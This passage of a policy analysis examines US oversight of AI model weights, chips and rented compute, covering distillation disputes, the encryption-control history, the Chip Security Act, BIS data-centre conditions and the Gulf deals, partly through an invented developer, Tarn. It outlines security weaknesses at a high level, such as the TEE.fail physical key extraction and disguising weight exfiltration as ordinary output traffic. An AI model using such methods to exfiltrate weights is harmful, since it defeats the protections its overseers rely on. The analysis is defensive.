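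If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, less than a thousandth of the 20 trillion used to train the model in the earlier example. Distillation on this scale can teach a model useful skills, but it cannot replace most of the model's training. Mahmood thinks distillation may explain why Chinese models stay a few months behind American ones. The gap could also come from published research, similar chips, or the fact that a goal is easier to reach once someone has shown it is possible. He accepts that it is hard to estimate how much distillation has helped.

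The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to establish whether distillation took place. US officials accused its developer, Moonshot AI, of training it on answers from Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert judged that Fable 5 had probably come out too late to matter. The release dates support his view, because Fable 5 was public for about three days in June and another two weeks in July before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot might still have used answers from an older American model.

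It is also unclear when distillation breaks the law. Lohn told the commission that he could not say whether US laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage forbid it. An industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), defends distillation as a common way to improve and test models, but accepts that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern. Declarations would rarely expose distillation, so developers could instead share information about suspicious accounts with each other and the government, as Lohn recommends.

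Published weights also limit what reporting can achieve. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, and anyone can download them. Four days earlier, the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published a joint assessment of the model's cyber abilities, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
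| Most serious outcome achieved, in 41 tasks that involved known software flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated company network with 32 steps | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete runs through that network, out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same performance from them. The results show that downloadable models were useful for serious work by mid-2026 but well behind closed models on the hardest tasks.

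Reports are most useful for models that can do something the best downloadable model cannot. The trigger suggested earlier would cover a developer's most capable models of the past year. If downloadable models catch up after about seven months, it would require reports on many models for roughly five months longer than necessary. But a general lag is a poor guide to particular dangers, as the score of zero out of 41 shows. Officials could instead remove a model from the list once a downloadable one matched it on the abilities that concern them.

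Even defenders of downloadable models accept that publication is irreversible. In a joint letter, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. After Kimi K3 came out, US officials suggested several ways to restrict the use of Chinese models. Those measures might change which models American companies run, but they would not delete copies people already have.

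### What happened to controls on encryption

The United States has tried before to control software that anyone can copy. For many years it treated strong encryption as a munition. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and US officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide from American intelligence.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that he needed one for the program, a set of instructions in English, and his academic paper. It dropped its claim over the paper only after he sued.

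President Clinton moved most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules in December 1996. Under those rules, posting encryption source code online could count as an export, because foreigners might download it. The rules did not cover the same code printed in a book, though the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The rules were therefore a prior restraint, because speakers needed official permission before publishing. Officials could refuse permission on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy. They had no deadline once a case reached the President, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

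The decision was narrower than people often suggest. The judges expressed no view on machine-readable object code, and they noted that the government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security. Less than five months later, on 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government then relaxed its rules, and the larger group never ruled on the constitutional question.

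Two other appeals courts did decide whether the First Amendment protects code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that it protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

Officials replaced most of the licensing in stages. In January 2000, the Commerce Department's export bureau (then BXA, now BIS) freed mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from most encryption controls after reviewing and classifying them. BIS's June 2002 rule let companies export stronger mass-market products to most countries after a 30-day review. For less sensitive products, BIS (2010) replaced the 30-day wait with a registration and an annual report in which companies classified their own products. BIS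 (2011) confirmed that the rules allowed companies to post mass-market encryption software for free, anonymous download in any country.

Controls on published source code also loosened. By 2002, people could export it once they had notified the government. In 2021, BIS dropped the notification requirement except for code that uses "non-standard cryptography", and estimated that it would receive 80% fewer notifications about public encryption software, according to Sidley (2021).

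| Period | Mass-market products | Published source code |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–1999 | Licence for most strong encryption | Licence before posting online |
| From 2000 | Review and classification, extended to stronger products in 2002 | Notice to the government |
| From 2010 | Self-classification and annual reports for many products | Notice to the government |
| From 2021 | Less reporting for some products | Notice for non-standard cryptography only |

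BIS's current rule, *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, still requires a licence for encryption exports to every country except Canada, though exceptions cover most products. According to BIS's *Semi-annual sales reports*, exporters of certain more sensitive items must still report their sales twice a year. Officials thus kept the most control over specialised products with identifiable buyers and gave up most of their control over code that anyone could download.

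This history supports using reports where licensing has become impractical. It also shows that a report can be nearly useless when it only gives the web address of public code, since officials could find most of that information with a search engine. That may be why BIS was willing to lose four-fifths of these notices. A report of a private transfer of weights can be more useful, because officials may have no other way to learn about the transfer.

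The comparison does not show that controls on weights would fail in the same way. Snuffle's source code fitted on fewer than four printed pages, and a capable programmer in any country could write something similar, whereas a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train and needs chips that few countries can make. Encryption companies also lobbied against the controls because they wanted to sell their software abroad, while most American frontier developers want to keep their best weights secret. The history also does not show that relaxing the rules was harmless, because the public cannot tell how much intelligence the government lost as a result.

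### Whether weights are speech

People are again invoking the encryption cases, this time in the argument over AI models. If weights are speech, a law requiring developers to get permission before publishing them could be an unconstitutional prior restraint. No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech dropped its lawsuit before a judge could consider its related argument about informational materials.

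EFF, a digital-rights group that challenged the encryption rules in the 1990s, argues that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns. It objects most to export controls that one official can impose without clear standards, though it accepts that serious cyber risks may justify limited regulation. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on other cases, some protecting Americans' right to receive information from any source and some protecting editorial choices. In his view, those choices include how a developer selects training data and sets a model's guardrails.

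An essay in Lawfare argues that the First Amendment gives no general right to distribute weights. It responds to a comment to the government, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which used the source-code cases to warn against export controls on published weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) examines the underlying distinction between what weights do and what they express.

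The analogy with source code is weak in one important respect. The *Bernstein* majority emphasised that people write source code for other people to read, but training produces weights automatically, and nobody reads them that way. A trillion parameters, printed at 1,000 a page, would fill a billion pages. Weights are closer to object code, whose legal status the judges left undecided.

But the judges also rejected the idea that a work loses protection because it has a practical function. Researchers share weights so that others can study a model and check their results, which closely resembles scientific communication. Barthold's argument about editorial choices is stronger for a model's answers, which express those choices to a reader, than for the weights themselves. A court could reasonably protect a researcher who publishes weights with a scientific paper and give much less protection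 to a company that privately sells its weights to one foreign buyer. If the court followed *Bernstein*, it could not dismiss the researcher's claim merely because the rule affected foreign readers, since the majority said that losing a foreign audience also burdens the speaker.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The *Bernstein* majority listed three from an earlier Supreme Court case: a short, fixed limit on any delay, prompt review by a court, and a duty on the government to go to court and prove its case. It noted that judges disagree about whether the third applies to every licensing system. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic would compare poorly with these standards, because it took effect at once and set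 no date for a decision.

A voluntary declaration raises few of these problems, since a developer can go ahead without filing. The effect of a compulsory report depends mainly on whether the developer has to wait for an answer. If Tarn must tell officials 30 days before it sends its weights abroad but may then proceed, the rule resembles the old notice requirement for published encryption code. If Tarn needs approval, the rule is a licence, and Congress would be wise to include the deadlines and court review that the encryption rules lacked. Courts might still object to a compulsory notice as forced speech, though they have generally been more tolerant of laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts.

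### What a report can do before and after a transfer

Officials who learn of a planned transfer can check the buyer, ask for better security, suggest that the developer provide online access instead of the weights, or block the deal if another law allows it, as British ministers did with the University of Manchester's sensor designs. Once a foreign buyer has a readable copy, it may still agree to return or delete the copy, but officials cannot count on that.

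A later report can still serve as a warning. Suppose Tarn discovers in May 2027 that someone has copied Tarn-4 from its site abroad. Officials who know what the model can do could tell hospitals, banks and software companies which kinds of attack to prepare for. Lohn points out that writing a fix for a software flaw is often easier than getting it installed, because some systems are hard to restart and updates occasionally crash them. Even a few weeks' notice could therefore help defenders. Officials could also alert other developers that use the same maintenance company.

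The report can also help investigators work out who took the copy. Tarn's declaration covers 14 engineers who can open the weights and 22 technicians who can touch the machines, so an investigation could start with 36 people instead of everyone at both companies. That list would not include an outside hacker, and investigators who relied on it too heavily might accuse an innocent technician. But if they found from the logs that a copy had left from one site, they could still use the declaration to find out who owned the site and who worked there at the time.

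Studying a suspicious foreign model is a less reliable way to identify the source. Mahmood mentions that DeepSeek's V3 model often called itself ChatGPT, and treats this as a sign of large-scale distillation. But the model could also have picked up the name from the many ChatGPT conversations on public web pages. A declaration can strengthen or weaken such evidence by showing whether the foreign developer had any connection with a place that held the weights.

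Attribution may lead to a prosecution, as in Ding's case, or to sanctions, and it may deter other thieves. Both attribution and warning depend on speed and on knowing exactly what the foreign party obtained. A developer that suspects someone has taken a copy should therefore report it within hours, even if it is still investigating. The report should say which version was taken, what that version can do and who could access it, because officials can act on those facts even if they never find the copy.

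## Conditions a reviewer could set for chips, compute and weights

Officials can do little about weights once someone has copied them, so conditions on weights have to prevent copying. A breach of conditions on chips or rented compute is easier to correct afterwards. Suppose a reviewer is ready to clear the foreign data centre of Tarn, the invented developer. A state fund owns 40% of the data centre's landlord, and 22 technicians have physical access to the machines. The clearance could set separate conditions for the 4,096 chips, for anyone who rents time on them, and for the copy of the Tarn-4 model that runs there.

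### Counting and locating chips

The reviewer could require Tarn and its landlord to keep a list of the chips' serial numbers, admit inspectors, ask permission before selling or moving a chip, and prove periodically that the chips are still in the country. If they broke these conditions, the government could fine them, demand the chips back or refuse to license more chips. Refusal is a serious threat because data centres must keep buying newer chips.

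Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips on the list instead of every one. If 5% of Tarn's chips were missing, a sample of 60 serial numbers would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only one eight-chip server were missing, the chance would be about 11%. It is also important that inspections be unannounced, because an owner with a month's warning could fill the empty racks with borrowed chips. Rehman (2026) makes this objection in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* to a bill that calls only for "periodic" audits.

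Smuggling is the main reason for such conditions. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough to fill Tarn's site 110 times. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told her that indictments and press investigations had exposed more than ten schemes. Nobody knows how much more smuggling remains undetected. A chip often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and any of them can divert it.

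*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace likely routes for chips, including purchases by universities, shipments through South-East Asia, and the corporate network behind a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips. US prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped to smuggle chips to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

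A ban on resale binds only the company that accepts it, so officials also need to know when chips change hands. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) suggested that BIS use its existing powers to require notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip. Tarn's own site is a less likely source of smuggled chips, because Tarn pays for all 4,096 and would notice if some stopped working.

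Location checks could reduce the need for visits. In the most promising method, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than two milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The smuggler could still cheat by extracting the key and putting it in another device near the server.

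CSET's researchers compared several methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and this timing method met all four criteria, while video inspections, GPS and inventory software did not meet the security criterion. Inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timing in the more than 10 million scenarios the researchers simulated. Tavenner reports that the researchers would keep inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results.

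The timing method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It could show that Tarn's chips had not gone to China, but not that they were still in Tarn's hall rather than in another company's building across the city. Nvidia plans to require location checks from specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date.

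US authorities already use a simpler method to track some chips, secretly putting tracking devices in shipments they consider likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices can expose smuggling on the way to a data centre, but are little help once someone has unpacked the chips.

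### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require checks on exported chips. The original *Chip Security Act* (2025) defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, hardware and physical measures. Its sponsors argued that better detection could allow larger and faster shipments to more countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026 and presented it mainly as a measure against smuggling (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

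That version would give the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism for exported covered chips. Commerce could accept on-site audits or choose another method, such as signal timing. It would also have a year to write a rule requiring reports to BIS when a check cannot rule out that a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Rehman notes that the 2025 version allowed only 180 days for both steps. Stronger mechanisms might take four years, because Commerce would have two years to study them and up to two more to require them.

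On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. The next day, The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days. If the final law keeps the March timetable, the checks would become compulsory by about December 2027.

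The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's later plan for its cloud customers supports his account, at least for basic location checks.

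Other critics accept the bill's aim but doubt that the bill would achieve it. Shao (2026), in a law journal note, finds its language ambiguous and its enforcement mechanisms inadequate. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, in Tech Policy Press, argues that location tracking does not fit the way companies build, install and move chips. A location check also cannot show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rented chips in Malaysia, the check would show only that the chips were in Malaysia.

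### Checking who rents compute

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where a chip is from checks on who uses its computing power and for what purpose. If Tarn rented spare capacity to a foreign customer, a reviewer could ask it to identify the customer's ultimate owner, record how many chips the customer used and for how long, and keep the ability to stop the customer's work at any time.

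Usage records are the most mature of these measures because cloud companies already keep them for billing. They also show large training runs clearly. At a third of its rated speed, Tarn's entire site would need just over a year to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a customer doing close to that much work there would account for most of the recorded usage. A customer could hide some of the work by splitting it among several providers, though training one model across distant sites is slower and harder.

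Identity checks are less reliable because a restricted company can rent through a subsidiary or a reseller. Purpose is even harder to check. The records might show that a customer used 500 chips for a month, but not whether it was training a model to design medicines or weapons. Tarn could inspect the customer's software and data, but many legitimate customers would refuse to let a competitor do that.

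If a customer breaks the rules, Tarn can cut off its access within minutes. Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 showed that a developer can shut off access even for a whole service. But a customer keeps the weights of any model it has already trained and downloaded, so a reviewer could require Tarn to hold any very large download for a day or two while someone checks it. Tarn itself would also need to control the shut-off, since a landlord might be reluctant to disconnect a paying customer or one with ties to the host government.

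### BIS's trusted data centres

BIS has tried to combine many of these conditions in a single approval. Under its Data Center Validated End User programme, created in 2024, an operator can apply for trusted status and then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the programme in two. Companies from the United States and 18 partners could seek a universal status covering most of the world. Other companies could seek a national status for one country at a time, except those from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

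An approved operator had to:

- report its chips to BIS twice a year, including any it had lost, moved or resold;
- keep records for five years and let BIS inspect them on site;
- vet everyone who could enter the data centre without an escort;
- have an accredited outside assessor confirm its security every year; and
- give BIS a list of its customers, if it held the national status.

Operators seeking the national status also had to explain how they would show that chips had not left the country. BIS gave signal timing as an example of one method. An operator that broke the terms could lose its status and its access to more chips.

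The rule also limited how much computing power could go abroad. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that holders of the universal status had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. BIS measured the other limits in total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation and is about 36,000 for a B200.

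| Limit | Total processing performance | Approximate number of B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, for one buyer in a year | 26.9 million | 750 |
| Ordinary licences, for one country from 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 22,000 |
| One company with national status, in one country by the end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 119,000 |

Tarn's 4,096 chips would have used about 19% of an ordinary country's three-year allowance, so its landlord would have had good reason to apply for trusted status. The landlord's ownership would probably not have been an obstacle, because the programme screened for influence from China and other embargoed countries, and the landlord's 40% owner is an arm of the host state. A foreign-access reviewer would have to ask about that owner separately.

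BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The 2024 programme is older than the rule, so an operator could in principle still apply to it. But BIS's 2025 version of the conditions has had no real test.

### Licensing and protecting weights

The AI Diffusion Rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Tarn-4, at 1.2 × 10²⁶, would have been just above the threshold. However, a company based in the United States or a partner country could send its weights to its own sites in most of the world without a licence if the sites met the security conditions. The rule was therefore mainly a security standard for developers like Tarn. BIS would normally have refused licences to send weights to companies based outside the United States and the partner countries.

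BIS exempted published weights, and also closed models less powerful than the best published model. The threshold would therefore have risen as published models improved, which avoids controlling technology that anyone can get. But BIS measured power by an average of widely used benchmarks, so a closed model could have been exempt because a published one matched its average score, even if the closed model was much better at cyberattacks.

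When BIS withdrew the rule, it said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. These objections mostly concern the country limits and the licensing, and a reviewer could still use the security conditions in individual clearances.

| Condition on weights | How a reviewer could check it | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights only at approved sites | Compare the approved list with the developer's transfer logs | Mature for sites the developer declares, but cannot reveal a secret copy |
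| Give few people access, and vet them | Compare the staff list with login records, and test whether others can get in | Mature: banks and defence contractors do this |
| Encrypt the weights while the model runs | Have the machine prove which software it is running before it receives the key | On sale, but weak against someone who can touch the machine |
| Limit outgoing data | Measure traffic, and try to smuggle out a dummy file | Partly mature, and difficult at a busy site |
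| Commission a yearly independent audit | Read the full audit and repeat some of the tests | Mature for cloud services, newer for weights |
| Keep the newest models at home | Check which version is on the servers | Simple, but costs the developer business |

Encryption during use is the condition most relevant to a foreign landlord. Chipmakers sell processors with a protected mode that keeps data encrypted outside the processor. Before releasing the decryption key, the developer can have the machine produce a signed report of its settings and software. This protects well against a remote hacker or another customer on the same cloud.

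Encryption is less reliable against a technician with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD server processors. With those keys, they could also fake the reports used to verify Nvidia's protected mode. The attack requires physical access, which Tarn's landlord has. A reviewer should therefore combine encryption with locked cabinets, cameras and a rule that technicians never work alone, and Tarn should receive the alarms directly.

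Limits on outgoing data also work less well in a busy data centre than in theory. The AI Diffusion Rule required extra protection for any connection through which someone could extract the weights within six months. For a one-terabyte file, that threshold is about half a megabit per second. Tarn's servers would exceed it just by answering customers. If each of the 512 servers produced 3,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, together they would send roughly 49 megabits per second. At that speed, a thief who could disguise the weights as ordinary answers could extract them in less than two days.

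A limit on speed alone therefore cannot protect a large site. To address this, BIS required fast connections to offer only narrow functions, such as answering a prompt, and to have defences against extraction. A reviewer could test those defences by planting a harmless file the same size as the model weights and hiring experts to try to extract it.

Keeping the newest models in the United States avoids most of these difficulties, and Tarn could still serve foreign customers from there. The signal's round trip to a customer 10,000 kilometres away would add about a tenth of a second, which hardly matters for an answer that takes several seconds. Local electricity supplies and laws that require data to stay in the country are better reasons than speed to run a model abroad. But if each model had to wait six months, a developer that releases six a year would be three models behind at its foreign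 sites. A reviewer could limit the delay to models that are unusually good at cyberattacks or other dangerous tasks.

A reviewer could also set a security goal and leave the methods to Tarn. RAND, a US research organisation, proposed five security levels for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Level one is meant to stop amateurs, level three criminal gangs and insiders, level four the routine operations of leading states, and level five the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels make clear which attackers Tarn has to stop, but a reviewer can't confirm that Tarn has reached one from a checklist alone, without having someone attempt a break-in.

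For weights, the penalty should apply when a safeguard fails, even if no one has stolen the weights. For example, if the access logs stopped for a day, the conditions could require Tarn to withdraw the key and remove the model until it found out why. Officials could reopen the clearance if Tarn repeatedly ignored such failures.

### Four ways to enforce security

In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) asked how the government could get developers to adopt such safeguards. They examined seven security regimes in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and drew on interviews with experts. They found that a regime needs a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, ways to verify compliance, and enforcement. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps in their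 security. The researchers also set out four models for an AI security regime.

| Model | Who would run it | Strongest sanction | Security, in RAND's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory government standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | Suspending a developer's operations | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | An AI branch of FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies | Loss of the authorisation | Medium |
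| Industry certification | A consortium of companies and other interested parties | Loss of the certificate | Medium to low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Each developer, with help from the government | None | Low |

Only the compulsory model would include in-person inspections and require developers to undergo attempted break-ins by government testers. Under voluntary collaboration, the government could offer such tests to developers that want them. The compulsory model would also impose the greatest burden on industry. Mitch and colleagues do not choose one model over the others, because the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers expect AI to become. Their ratings are informed judgments about regimes that do not yet exist.

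A foreign-access clearance most resembles the authorisation for federal use, since a developer would choose whether to apply but would have to meet the conditions afterwards. The study warns that strict requirements can discourage companies from joining such a scheme. In the earlier calculation, Tarn would file only if it put the chance of a challenge above 2.7%. That threshold would rise to about 17% if every clearance, rather than 12% of them, came with conditions costing $50 million. The increase would be smaller if Tarn already had most of the safeguards, as a careful developer should.

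### The Gulf agreements

The largest test of such conditions is in the Persian Gulf, where American companies are building data centres with state-backed partners. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati technology company, would build it, and American companies would operate data centres there. The Emirati government promised to bring its national-security rules closer to American ones and to protect US technology from diversion.

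In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports to G42 of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, and gave the Saudi company Humain a similar approval. It said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not list them in its announcement. Microsoft said the same month that its own licences for the Emirates carried strict cybersecurity conditions, and that it used its chips there to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. At least some frontier models were therefore already available from Gulf data centres.

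Outsiders can check the physical side of these promises fairly well. Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and trade records may show large shipments. If each chip needs roughly 2.2 kilowatts, as at Tarn's site, 35,000 chips would need about 77 megawatts, less than 2% of the planned campus's power. Outsiders could therefore notice if the campus grew much faster than the published approvals allowed.

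Congress and the public cannot check the conditions that matter most for weights. The announcements described investments, chips and megawatts, but not which models could run at each site, who would hold the keys, or what would happen after a breach. Confidential licences may address these points well. Keeping them confidential protects details that would help a thief, but Congress and the public then have to trust the officials who negotiated the deals. The government could publish general conditions, such as whether an outside auditor visits every year, without revealing security details such as camera locations.

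Tech Policy Press notes that the Gulf deals came as the US dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which left no clear multilateral standard for such exports. Individual agreements let officials adapt the terms to each partner. But a developer with sites in three countries may then need three sets of procedures, and inspectors would have to learn all of them.

### Who would do the monitoring

BIS would be the obvious agency to monitor chips, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes its resources as extremely constrained and a crackdown on smuggling as almost impossible. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* adds that more licensed trade will require more people to monitor licence conditions. The Chip Security Act could add to this work, since every failed location check may need an explanation and some will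 be false alarms.

Monitoring weights involves far fewer companies. With five developers and 20 foreign sites each, as in the earlier example, there would be 100 sites to monitor. Visiting each site twice a year would require about 26 inspectors if each visit took three people two weeks, including travel and the report. Another 14 people could review logs and owners and organise test break-ins. At an assumed $250,000 a person, the team of 40 would cost $10 million a year. That is small compared with Tarn's $300 million lease, but it is two-thirds of the current budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

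Hiring qualified inspectors would be harder than paying for them. An inspector who can count chips may not be able to tell whether a server's protected mode is genuine, and the few engineers who can are in demand at the companies they would inspect. The 200 visits a year would also be five times the number CFIUS made in 2025 for all its agreements.

Private auditors could do some of the work, as they did under BIS's plan for trusted data centres. But a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. The government could reduce this risk by assigning the auditor and repeating a few of the tests. Chipmakers could run the location checks, though Nvidia would then be reporting on its own customers. BIS would therefore need the raw results as well as Nvidia's summary.

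American inspectors also need permission to enter a building in another country. Before the weights arrive, Tarn should have to get written consent from its landlord, and the US government should have to get it from the host state. If the landlord or the host state later refused entry, Tarn could remove its keys and model the same day, but the inspectors could not check whether a copy remained.
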